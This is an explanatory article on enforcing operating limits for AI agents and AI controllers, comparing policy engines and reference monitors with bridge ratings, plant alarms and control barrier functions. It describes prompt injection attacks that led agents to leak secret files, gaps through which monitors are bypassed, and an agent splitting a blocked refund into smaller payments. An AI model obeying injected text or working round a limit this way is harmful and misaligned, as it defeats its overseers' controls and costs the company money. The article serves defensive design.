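# Operating limits for AI systems: constraints, state models and policy engines

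## What an operating limit is and what enforces it

An operating limit is a bound on what an autonomous system may do, which another component enforces while the system runs. A speed governor on a lorry is an old, simple example. Above a set speed, it cuts the fuel however hard the driver presses the pedal. Engineers now put such limits on both artificial intelligence (AI) controllers that operate machines and AI agents that work inside a company's computer systems. Such an agent combines a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, with tools, which are functions that read data or change something in the world. The model's request to run a tool is called a tool call.

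*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on limits for aircraft and other machines, uses the example of a car driving straight at a wall. If an AI controller operates the throttle and brakes, the limit is that the car never touches the wall. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a customer-service agent for an online retailer. Without controls, the agent could pay refunds above its authorised amount or open one customer's records while serving another. For a refund agent like this, which reads orders and issues payments, the limit is that no customer gets back more than they paid.

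### Limits compared with prompts and training

Developers usually restrict an agent by telling it the rules. As *NOMOS* (2026) describes it, a developer writes a rule, such as a refund policy, into the system prompt, which the model reads before it starts work, and relies on the model's reasoning for compliance. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these "Pretty Please" policies because they guide behaviour without guaranteeing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 depend on the model following its prompt.

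A model can break such a rule without anyone attacking it. In the experiments in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents still violated their constraints when researchers reminded them of those constraints at every step and told them to comply. Attackers can also cause violations through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. This can work because an LLM takes in commands and data as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart.

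*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) compared a prompt with a limit. An agent was asked to summarise a document containing a hidden instruction, disguised as a compliance audit, to send secret files to an outside address. With a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent out top-secret merger plans in all five trials. With a monitor outside the agent checking each email, no secrets got out in any trial. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and now old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. But the paper also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as airline service agents, with the airline's full policy in the prompt. Over four attempts at each task, the monitor blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model.

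Like a prompt, training a model to behave makes bad actions rarer but doesn't let anyone predict what the model will do with the next input. AWS advises treating the model as an untrusted actor because injected commands or the model's own errors can defeat both training and prompts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, similarly treats prompt injection as a risk that no product will fully remove. It recommends deterministic safeguards on the system's actions, meaning ordinary code that gives the same decision for the same input.

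According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model controls what it can do. Both are worth having, because an agent whose instructions steer it away from forbidden actions is blocked less often and gets more work done.

### The enforcement loop

For machines, Hobbs and colleagues write the limit as a function:

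u_act = f(x, u_des)

Here x is the state of the machine, which for the car is its position and speed. u_des is the command the AI controller requests, and u_act is the command that reaches the throttle and brakes. The function keeps the state within the constraints and, subject to that, keeps u_act as close to u_des as possible. Most of the time the two commands are equal. Engineers call such a component a safety filter, and they call bounding an unverified controller in this way run-time assurance.

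The loop for a software agent has the same steps. To compare the two, suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its monitor, the component that checks whether the system is about to break a limit, runs ten times a second. A customer is asking the refund agent for a second refund on the same order.

| Step | Car approaching a wall | Refund agent |
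|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes an action | Hold the present speed | Pay the customer $120 |
| The monitor reads the state | 26 metres from the wall, 20 metres per second | Order total $120, already refunded $120 |
| The monitor evaluates the rule | A tenth of a second later the car would have 24 metres left and need 25 | Refunds would come to $240 on a $120 order |
| The monitor allows, changes or replaces the action | Full braking replaces the command | The payment does not go out, and the agent receives the reason |
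| The result updates the state | Sensors report a new distance and speed | The refund total stays at $120, and the log gains a denial |

The two cases differ at the fourth step. When a monitor withholds a payment, the money stays where it is and the agent can try something else. Withholding the car's command isn't enough, because the car would keep rolling into the wall. The monitor also has to hand control to a simpler fallback controller while that controller can still prevent the crash.

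This is why the car's rule accounts for what will happen next. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid crashing. It is inside the constraint set, which contains all the states that break no rule at this moment, but outside the safe set, which contains the states from which the rules can still be kept for all future time. The refund agent's difficulty is with the past, because a second payment of $120 looks the same as the first without a record of earlier payments. The car's monitor gets nearly everything it needs from two sensor readings, whereas somebody has to design and maintain the refund agent's record.

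### What has to be trusted

The main advantage of this arrangement is that the AI itself need not be trusted, because a sound safety filter's guarantee holds whatever controller it is used with. According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they update the controller. They caution that although a filter raises confidence in a system, it does not justify using a controller in which nobody has any confidence.

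For the car, the list still includes the sensors, the monitor, the logic that switches between controllers, the fallback, the brakes and the designers' model of the car. On ice the car needs more than 25 metres to stop, so a guarantee that assumes 25 metres fails. Faulty inputs can even make a limit dangerous. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system, Auto GCAS, that takes over from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. If the navigation unit failed and gave the system the wrong direction for up, the system could roll the aircraft over and pull it down. Designers guard against such failures with simple checks, for example that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal and that readings fall within a reasonable range.

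For agents, Palumbo and colleagues trust the code that intercepts actions, the record of what has happened, and the monitor that applies the rules. Their guarantee also requires complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect, and faithful observation, which means that the facts the monitor works from are true. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *Sapien*, a monitor built at Google for general-purpose agents. They assume in addition that the tools work as documented and that the request really came from the user. If the refund agent's payment tool charges a card instead of crediting it, the monitor will approve the call and the customer will lose money.

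The rule itself can also be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to writing rules in the company's policy language Cedar, gives the requirement that refunds are "limited to $500 or less". Its example rule permits only amounts under 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake does little harm, but a policy engine, the software that checks each proposed action against written rules, enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

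### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers reached this design half a century ago. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) observed that barriers around the machine don't stop someone who already has legitimate access, so the defence has to be in the mechanism that runs the programs. The study called this mechanism a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. A refund agent that has just read a poisoned message is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user, because it has valid access to the payment system and nobody can rely on how it will use that access.

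Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it doesn't need to bypass it. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise no one can know that it meets the first two requirements.

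A Honeywell computer of the period met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file the program had to call the operating system, which ran mostly with that check switched off. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

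The same requirements apply to present-day monitors for agents. The one that Palumbo and colleagues built intercepts tool calls and ordinary web requests, but code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it. In one of their tests, the few attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check. Tampering is a concern for coding agents because their job is to edit files. Claude Code saves some of its permission rules in a folder inside the project the agent is working on. It treats that folder as protected, but one optional mode skips the permission prompt even for writes there. Anthropic advises using that mode only inside an isolated environment.

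The engineering traditions agree most closely that the enforcing mechanism should be small. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, roll the wings level and pull up, which engineers could verify in advance. Cedar leaves out loops so that every evaluation ends quickly and software can analyse the rules mathematically. A second LLM judging the first would fail Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test completely.

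### Safety and liveness

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property, and "the car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. For the refund agent, never overpaying is a safety property, and eventually paying every valid claim is a liveness property.

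Schneider showed formally in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that blocking can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that halts a system when its next step would break a rule must judge the run without knowing what comes later, and it can reject a run only after a finite number of steps. A rule is therefore enforceable this way only if every run that violates it reaches a definite point after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. A monitor can block a $240 refund on a $120 order, but it can't enforce a rule that the customer must eventually receive the refund, because however long the wait has been, the payment could still be the next step.

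Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, because each violation of "No customer waits more than five days" happens at a definite moment. Schneider treats guarantees of access to a computer the same way, with a maximum waiting time. A monitor can then detect a breach, but a monitor that only blocks actions can't prevent it, because time passes anyway. Schneider notes that some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor of this kind. Monitors that add actions of their own can enforce somewhat more, but to guarantee the refund, a monitor would have to be able to issue it, which means containing a working refund system.

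Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their own monitor cannot respond if a hidden instruction leads an agent to stop working, because the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

Secrecy is hard to enforce for a different reason. A message gives away a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different. A monitor can't check this directly because it has data from only one run, and the check requires comparing that run with others that never took place. It has to enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program has read a file, which prevents leaks but also blocks much else.

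### What a tighter limit costs

Any mechanism that enforces a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it, so tightening a limit never allows a harm that the looser limit prevented, though it can block more harmless behavior. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that forbids every run, which would keep a car from hitting a wall by never letting it move.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. Each row of the table shows the same agent with a different limit added. In every row, the agent's prompt repeats the user's request, which is itself a mild defence.

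| Limit added | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules on where each action and its details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The last step is a poor tradeoff because it eliminates almost half of the remaining useful work, and the difference between 0.9% and 0.6% is within the variation from run to run. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures are out of date, but newer models may still show a similar tradeoff.

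How much a limit reduces task success also depends on how well it fits the task. *Sapien* writes a fresh policy for each request, and with four newer models it completed only 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent without limits. According to its designers' analysis, those policies rule out 93 to 95% of attacks even when the attacker fully controls the agent. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, a few short checks on tool calls improved both safety and task success. In the airline tests of Palumbo and colleagues, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the monitor on. In customer service, a forbidden action is often also a wrong one, and an agent that is stopped and told why gets another chance to complete the task correctly.

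A limit can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block), and false blocks can lead to misses. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots could switch the system off, and it would then protect nobody. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so. Lift doors call for the opposite balance, because failing to notice a person is dangerous, while reopening for no reason is only a nuisance.

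## Deriving limits from hazards and choosing margins

Designing an operating limit means deciding what must not happen and turning that decision into a rule or number that a monitor can check. Safety engineers derive the rule by analysing hazards. To set the number, they work out how much can still go wrong after the limit takes effect and leave at least that much distance, called the margin, between the limit and the harm.

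### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers apply to aircraft, cars and other complex systems. It starts from commands that might cause harm, including commands from parts that are working as designed, whereas many older methods start from parts that might break.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage or a leak of sensitive information. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. At a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control whether it happens. They can't control the wind and may not be able to choose where the nearest town is. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause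 of a hazard, such as an aircraft coming too close to something on the ground. "Aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard either, because an aircraft has to be in that state to do its job.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation". A further constraint can require that, if two aircraft do come too close, something detects it and keeps them from colliding.

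Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between controllers and the things they control. Each controller, human or automated, acts on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. For a pilot, this is a mental model. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that has to make a decision without any feedback to base it on.

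The analysts then go through every command and look for four kinds of unsafe control action. The handbook's main example is the automatic brake on an airliner:

- A controller fails to give a command that the situation needs. The brake does not come on during landing.
- A controller gives a command that causes a hazard. The brake comes on during a normal take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brake comes on too many seconds after touchdown.
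- The command stops too soon or goes on too long. The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

According to the handbook, these four categories are provably complete. Each entry must state the context in which the action is unsafe, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Analysts list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it already exists, since in the worst case the safeguard doesn't work. They invert each entry to get a constraint on the controller, such as "the brake must not come on during a normal take-off".

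Finally, the analysts look for causes. When an anti-skid system is working, wheel speed can briefly read zero while the aircraft is still moving fast. A brake controller that treats this reading as a sign that the aircraft has stopped won't brake, even though no part has failed. For security, the handbook has analysts also ask how an adversary could cause the same false reading.

### Applying STPA to the refund agent

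For the refund agent, the losses could include the company paying money it did not owe and a customer never receiving money they were owed. The corresponding hazards are that refunds on an order exceed what the company owes (H-1) and that a valid claim is still unpaid after five days (H-2). In the control structure, managers set the refund policy, the agent sends commands to the payment system, and the payment system returns confirmations. The table covers one command, "pay refund".

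| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The agent leaves a valid claim unpaid for more than five days (H-2) | Someone must pay or review every valid claim within five days |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent pays when the new total would exceed what the customer paid (H-1) | Total refunds must not exceed the amount paid |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms the return (H-1) | For returned goods, payment must follow confirmation |
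| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly credits continue after the customer's subscription ends (H-1) | Credits must stop when the subscription ends |

The fourth row doesn't apply to a single payment because it has no duration. For commands with an adjustable quantity, the handbook also has analysts check for too little, too much and the wrong direction. For example, a refund can be too small, too large or sent to the wrong person's card.

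The search for causes reveals requirements that the table does not. Suppose the payment system pays a refund but its confirmation never arrives. The agent concludes that the payment failed and pays again. A dishonest customer can produce the same result by writing that the money never came. In both cases the agent's process model is wrong, so a monitor that relied on the agent's account of past refunds would be wrong too. The monitor therefore has to read the payment system's own records, and the payment system has to recognise a repeated request.

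STPA gives the form of a limit but often not its numerical value. For example, the brake constraint in the STPA handbook leaves the permitted number of seconds blank.

### From requirements to information-flow rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn STPA results into rules that code can enforce on agents. It uses the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain, naming the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

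Their analysis leads to two requirements: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected by a change. Software can't check "private" or "promptly" without more precise definitions, so the group rewrites both requirements. The first becomes an information-flow rule, which restricts where data may go. An event's details must be kept from anyone who isn't attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain information that must be kept from its recipient. Under the second, the agent must email each attendee directly after every change to an event.

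The first rule has a clear advantage over asking another language model to look for sensitive content, because it would block the leak even if nobody recognised that the appointment's title was embarrassing. The second rule is harder to enforce. A monitor that only blocks actions can't send the emails itself, although it could block every other tool call until the agent had sent them.

Doshi and colleagues sort data flows and sequences of tool calls into four groups: those the policy engine blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those it refers to the user. The engine needs labels showing what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The researchers would make these labels mandatory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The engine could then block data marked private from reaching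 any tool marked as able to write externally, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

The group tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using software that searches every possible run up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and harmless runs, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, were still possible. This supports the logic of the rules, but the group had not yet built the policy engine, and a wrong label would defeat it. They suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require someone to certify the labels. They limit the proposal to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

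STPA takes a lot of work, and researchers now have language models draft it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots prevent a model from skipping a category, but the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, so any command it leaves out gets no slots. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can also cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test. A person who knows the system therefore still has to check the draft, ideally starting with the control structure.

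### The operational design domain

A hazard analysis holds only for the conditions it covers, such as dry roads. Engineers therefore write down the conditions in which an autonomous system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For a driverless taxi, these might be certain streets, speeds up to a stated maximum, and any weather short of heavy rain or snow. If the conditions are measurable, the ODD can become an operating limit, with a monitor that starts the fallback when the car is about to leave the domain.

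The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their tests of a machine-learning component cover its whole domain, but it has not settled how they should do so. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and try it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

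Five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until the aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice. The researchers divided each range into bins, such as one for every second of remaining time, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this number to 192,000 by assuming the other aircraft flies level and leaving out the previous advice.

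They then removed combinations that could not lead to a near collision, which they define as a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With ten seconds left, an aircraft changing altitude at the maximum 3,200 feet a minute can cover about 533 feet, so a gap of 1,000 feet is safe. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, but it shows that a large amount of test data can miss most of a domain. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

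Full coverage would still not show that the system is safe, because a combination counts as covered when a single test falls within it, even if the system gave bad advice in that test. The reductions also leave gaps, because other aircraft do climb and descend, and bad advice could turn two separating aircraft back towards each other.

Road vehicles must handle many more conditions. Stefani and colleagues describe one process for automated driving that uses statistical clustering to reduce how many scenarios testers must run. They object that it doesn't account for complex interactions between conditions. Rain and darkness, for example, might each be manageable alone but dangerous together. Another approach divides the domain into small parts and builds the case for completeness one part at a time.

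A company could write a similar domain for its refund agent, listing the currencies, payment methods, order values and reasons for return that the agent may handle, and pass everything else to a person. The agent's inputs would be harder to cover in tests, because it also reads customers' messages, and nobody can sort all possible messages into bins. The aviation method needs quantities that have an order, such as altitude, and its designers exclude purely categorical ones. Testers can cover the monitor's inputs far more thoroughly than the agent's, because a refund limit depends on only a few fields, such as the order total and the amount already refunded.

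### How engineers set the load limit of a bridge

Civil engineers have a well-developed method for deriving numerical limits from loads and strengths. They start from limit states, the conditions in which a structure no longer serves its purpose. At a strength limit state, part of the structure breaks or buckles. At a service limit state, it cracks or bends too much in ordinary use. At a fatigue limit state, repeated loading has worn it out.

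In load and resistance factor design, engineers multiply each load by a factor, usually above 1, and the strength by a factor of 1 or less. The reduced strength must be at least as great as the increased loads. The less predictable a load is, the larger its factor. Engineers can predict the weight of a bridge's beams better than the thickness of the asphalt that road crews will lay over the years, so the factor is 1.25 for the beams and 1.50 for the asphalt.

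For an existing bridge, they rearrange the calculation to find out how much traffic it can carry. The result is a rating factor:

RF = (C − 1.25 DC − 1.50 DW) / (g (LL + IM))

C is the capacity of the part, DC is the effect of the structure's own weight, and DW is the effect of the road surface and any pipes or cables. LL + IM is the effect of traffic, including an allowance for the impact of moving vehicles. The factor g is 1.75 at the inventory level (traffic the bridge can carry regularly) and 1.35 at the operating level (the most traffic it may carry). The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Bridge Design Manual* (2025) gives these factors for strength calculations on concrete and steel bridges. According to the Florida Department of Transportation's *Bridge Load Rating Manual* (2017), unlimited traffic at the operating level may shorten a bridge's life.

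For example, a beam might have a bending capacity of 1,000 kilonewton-metres (kN·m), with DC at 300, DW at 50 and LL + IM at 400. The beam and road surface use 375 + 75 = 450 of the capacity, leaving 550 for traffic.

Inventory: RF = 550 / (1.75 × 400) = 0.79

Operating: RF = 550 / (1.35 × 400) = 1.02

A bridge passes if its factor is at least 1, so this one passes only at the operating level. This first check uses a standard design load that represents a range of heavy vehicles. According to *Load Rating of Steel Bridges* (2015), a handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, a bridge that passes at the inventory level can carry the standard legal trucks and, within certain limits, the heavier ones that some states allow. A bridge that passes only at the operating level can carry the standard legal trucks but perhaps not all of the heavier ones.

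The 0.79 therefore doesn't by itself require a weight limit. Engineers next rate the bridge for actual legal trucks, and the owner must post a limit if any of them rates below 1. For this step, WSDOT uses a traffic factor of 1.30 on roads with up to 1,000 trucks a day and as much as 1.45 on busier ones. Suppose a legal truck weighing 40 tons also produces 400 kN·m. On a quiet road it rates 550 / 520 = 1.06 and can cross. On a very busy road it rates 550 / 580 = 0.95. Multiplying the truck's weight by its rating factor gives the load the bridge can safely carry, about 38 tons in this case. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, lists a factor of 1.40, which it marks as a departure from the national manual. With that factor the truck would rate 0.98, so the bridge would need a posted limit even on the quiet road.

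Capacity also depends on the bridge's condition. In Washington, engineers multiply it by 0.90 if a part is in fair rather than good condition. That would reduce the example beam's capacity to 900 and its operating factor to 450 / 540 = 0.83. A 10% loss of strength lowers the rating by 18% because the bridge still has to support its own weight. Engineers apply a similar reduction to bridges in which the loss of one part could bring down the rest, such as those with only two main girders.

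The US federal regulation *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* (eCFR) gives bridge owners 30 days to put up a weight-limit sign after a rating shows the need for one, and requires them to close a bridge that can't carry 3 tons. As enforcement, a sign is closer to a prompt than to an operating limit, because drivers can read the rule on it but nothing at the bridge stops an overweight truck.

### Nested limits in process plants

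Refineries and chemical plants set several limits on the same quantity, each with its own response. Suppose a vessel can safely hold a pressure of 10 bar, its design limit, and normally runs at 6. In the worst fault engineers expect, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute.

An automatic shutdown, called a trip, takes one minute to act, during which the pressure rises by 0.1 bar. The gauge may also read 0.2 bar too low. The trip therefore has to be set at 9.7 bar or below. An alarm set lower than the trip gives the operators a chance to fix the problem without shutting down the plant. If they need 15 minutes, the pressure will rise by 1.5 bar in that time. The alarm's own gauge may also read 0.2 bar too low, so the alarm has to be set at 8.0 bar or below. It must also be far enough above 6 bar that ordinary fluctuations don't set it off. If no alarm setting meets both requirements, the engineers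 need a faster response, a better gauge or a stronger vessel.

Each margin in this example is a rate of change multiplied by a response time, plus an allowance for measurement error. Plants usually add a relief valve that opens mechanically at the design limit, as one of several layers of protection.

### A rate cap for the refund agent

The same reasoning gives a spending limit for the refund agent. Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of $10,000 from one fault and needs two hours to detect the fault and stop the agent. The monitor adds a payment to its total only when the payment system confirms it, so one payment of up to $1,000 could be on its way, uncounted, when the agent stops. In the worst case every payment during the fault is wrong:

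(hourly cap × 2 hours) + $1,000 ≤ $10,000

The cap is therefore $9,000 / 2 = $4,500 an hour.

The calculation assumes that the agent makes one payment at a time. If it could have five in progress, the company would have to set aside $5,000 for them, and the cap would fall to $2,500 an hour. If the monitor instead counted each payment when it was approved, the company would not have to set anything aside, and the cap could rise to $5,000. The response time affects the cap even more. If a fault could begin in the evening and go unnoticed for 14 hours, the cap would have to fall from the original $4,500 to about $640.

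Spending can also exceed the limit if the monitor resets its total on the hour. A fault that starts at 12:59 can then spend $4,500 before 1:00, another $4,500 before 2:00 and another $4,500 after 2:00, all within two hours. To prevent this, the total has to cover the most recent 60 minutes. If several agents run on the same model and instructions, one fault could affect them all, so they should share one cap.

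The company then has to compare the cap with its normal refund volume. If genuine refunds reach $6,000 in a busy hour, a $4,500 cap will block some of them. The company can accept that, tolerate a larger loss, or cut its response time to 90 minutes, which would raise the cap to $6,000. If refunds in its busiest hour total $2,500, it can set nested limits like those of the pressure vessel.

| Level | Pressure vessel | Refund agent |
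|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 6 bar | Up to $2,500 an hour |
| Alarm | 8.0 bar: operators investigate | $3,000 an hour: staff investigate |
| Automatic limit | 9.7 bar: the plant shuts down | $4,500 an hour: the monitor blocks further payments |
| Final limit | 10 bar: the relief valve opens | $10,000: the agent's payment account is empty |

The last row works only if the company doesn't refill the account automatically. None of these levels catches a slow fault quickly. An agent that wrongly pays out $100 an hour stays within the normal range, and over a 30-day month it would cost the company $72,000 unless the account ran out of money first. The company needs another check for slow faults, such as comparing refunds with the goods customers have returned.

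### Where the bridge comparison fails

Like the bridge formula, the rate cap subtracts what is already committed and divides what remains. But the cap has no equivalent of the formula's 1.75 or 1.35, and there is no sound way to use those values in it.

Those factors are based on statistics. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, treat load and strength as random variables and measure safety with a reliability index. In the simplest case, this is the average surplus of strength over load, divided by the standard deviation of that surplus. The rating for legal trucks has a target index of at least 2.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.6% if the surplus follows a bell curve.

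There is evidence that this approach works. The FHWA handbook reports a comparison of 74 bridges, each simulated a million times. Ratings from the modern method closely tracked the simulated reliability, while ratings from an older method, which was not calibrated this way, showed little relation to it. The underlying data were far from perfect, although engineers were measuring things that change slowly. The original traffic model used about 9,000 trucks weighed in Ontario in 1975, mostly ones that looked heavily loaded, and Nowak and Iatsko recalculated the factors partly because the old statistics dated from the 1970s and early 1980s.

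An AI agent has no such stable distribution. A company might find that its agent gets one refund in 10,000 wrong, but a new model, a revised prompt or an additional tool could suddenly change that rate.

Unlike the load on a bridge, an agent also searches for ways to finish its task when a limit blocks it. If a rule blocks a $900 refund because the limit is $500, the agent may try two payments of $450. It may do this without bad intent, since splitting the payment is a reasonable way to give the customer the money. A limit on an agent therefore has to apply to the total effect of its actions, however it divides them up.

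Attackers make average error rates even less useful. Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub and publish their contents. They point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can adapt to a particular defence. Someone who finds a message that produces a false refund can send it repeatedly, and the error rate for those messages could be close to 100%, however low the average rate was in testing.

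For these reasons, the limit on the refund agent should assume that every payment during a fault is wrong, as the $4,500 calculation does. The company then doesn't have to estimate how often the model fails, but it does need a reliable figure for how long people take to notice and stop a fault. It can measure this by staging faults at different times, including nights and weekends. It should use a figure close to the slowest response, because an attacker can choose when to strike.

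## Keeping physical controllers inside a safe set

The refund agent's spending cap has to cover the worst case because the agent is unpredictable. An AI controller can be just as unpredictable, but the machine it steers obeys physical laws. Engineers know roughly how hard a car can brake and how tightly an aircraft can turn. They can use these figures to calculate the last moment at which the machine can still avoid harm, and leave the AI in control until then.

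### The constraint set and the safe set

In the example of the car and the wall, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the hardest braking the car can manage. The constraint set contains every state in which d is at least 0, while the safe set also requires room to stop. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres, so the state is safe when

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

The value of h is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from this moment. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (m/s) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, h is 11.25 metres. If it is only 15 metres away, h is −3.75 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 6.7 m/s even with full braking.

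Full braking keeps h constant, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. A car that starts with h at 0 or above can therefore brake to a stop without h falling below 0. Control engineers call a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that this property depends on both the machine and its controller. If the fallback braked at only 3 m/s², the car would need 37.5 metres to stop, and the state at 30 metres would no longer be safe. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any available commands could achieve. For a car that can only brake, full braking achieves it.

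### Switching to a fallback

The simplest safety filter switches between two controllers. The AI normally drives, and a verified fallback, here full braking, takes over when the AI's next command would take the car out of the safe set. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to work from 1998 and quotes a later summary of the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

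At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the AI's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback's command replaces it. The car starts in the safe set, and both the commands that go through and the fallback's commands keep it there. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its commands.

If the car holds a steady 15 m/s, an ideal switch applies the brakes 18.75 metres from the wall. A real switch takes time to read the sensors, compute a response and apply the brakes. If that takes half a second, the car covers another 7.5 metres, so the switch has to act at 26.25 metres. If the designers forgot the delay and set the switch to act at 18.75 metres, the brakes would come on 11.25 metres from the wall and the car would hit it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

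Simplex needs a description of the safe set, a fallback that works from every state in it, and a model that can predict one step ahead, but it needs very little computing power. Its main drawback is abruptness, since the car goes from no braking to full braking in one step. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out parts and make the ride unpleasant, and that the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary.

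The fallback can be verified at run time instead of in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which an untrusted program, even a neural network, proposes an escape path at every step, and a trusted monitor checks whether the whole path is safe. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. It is a function such as h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

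rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the number α. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

In the example, α is 1 per second and h is 11.25 metres, so h may fall by at most 11.25 metres per second. At a steady 15 m/s it falls by 15. Full braking would stop it from falling at all, and partial braking slows its fall in proportion. The filter has to slow the fall by a quarter, which takes a quarter of full braking. In general, the braking b must satisfy

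b ≥ a(1 − αh/v) = 6 × (1 − 11.25/15) = 1.5 m/s²

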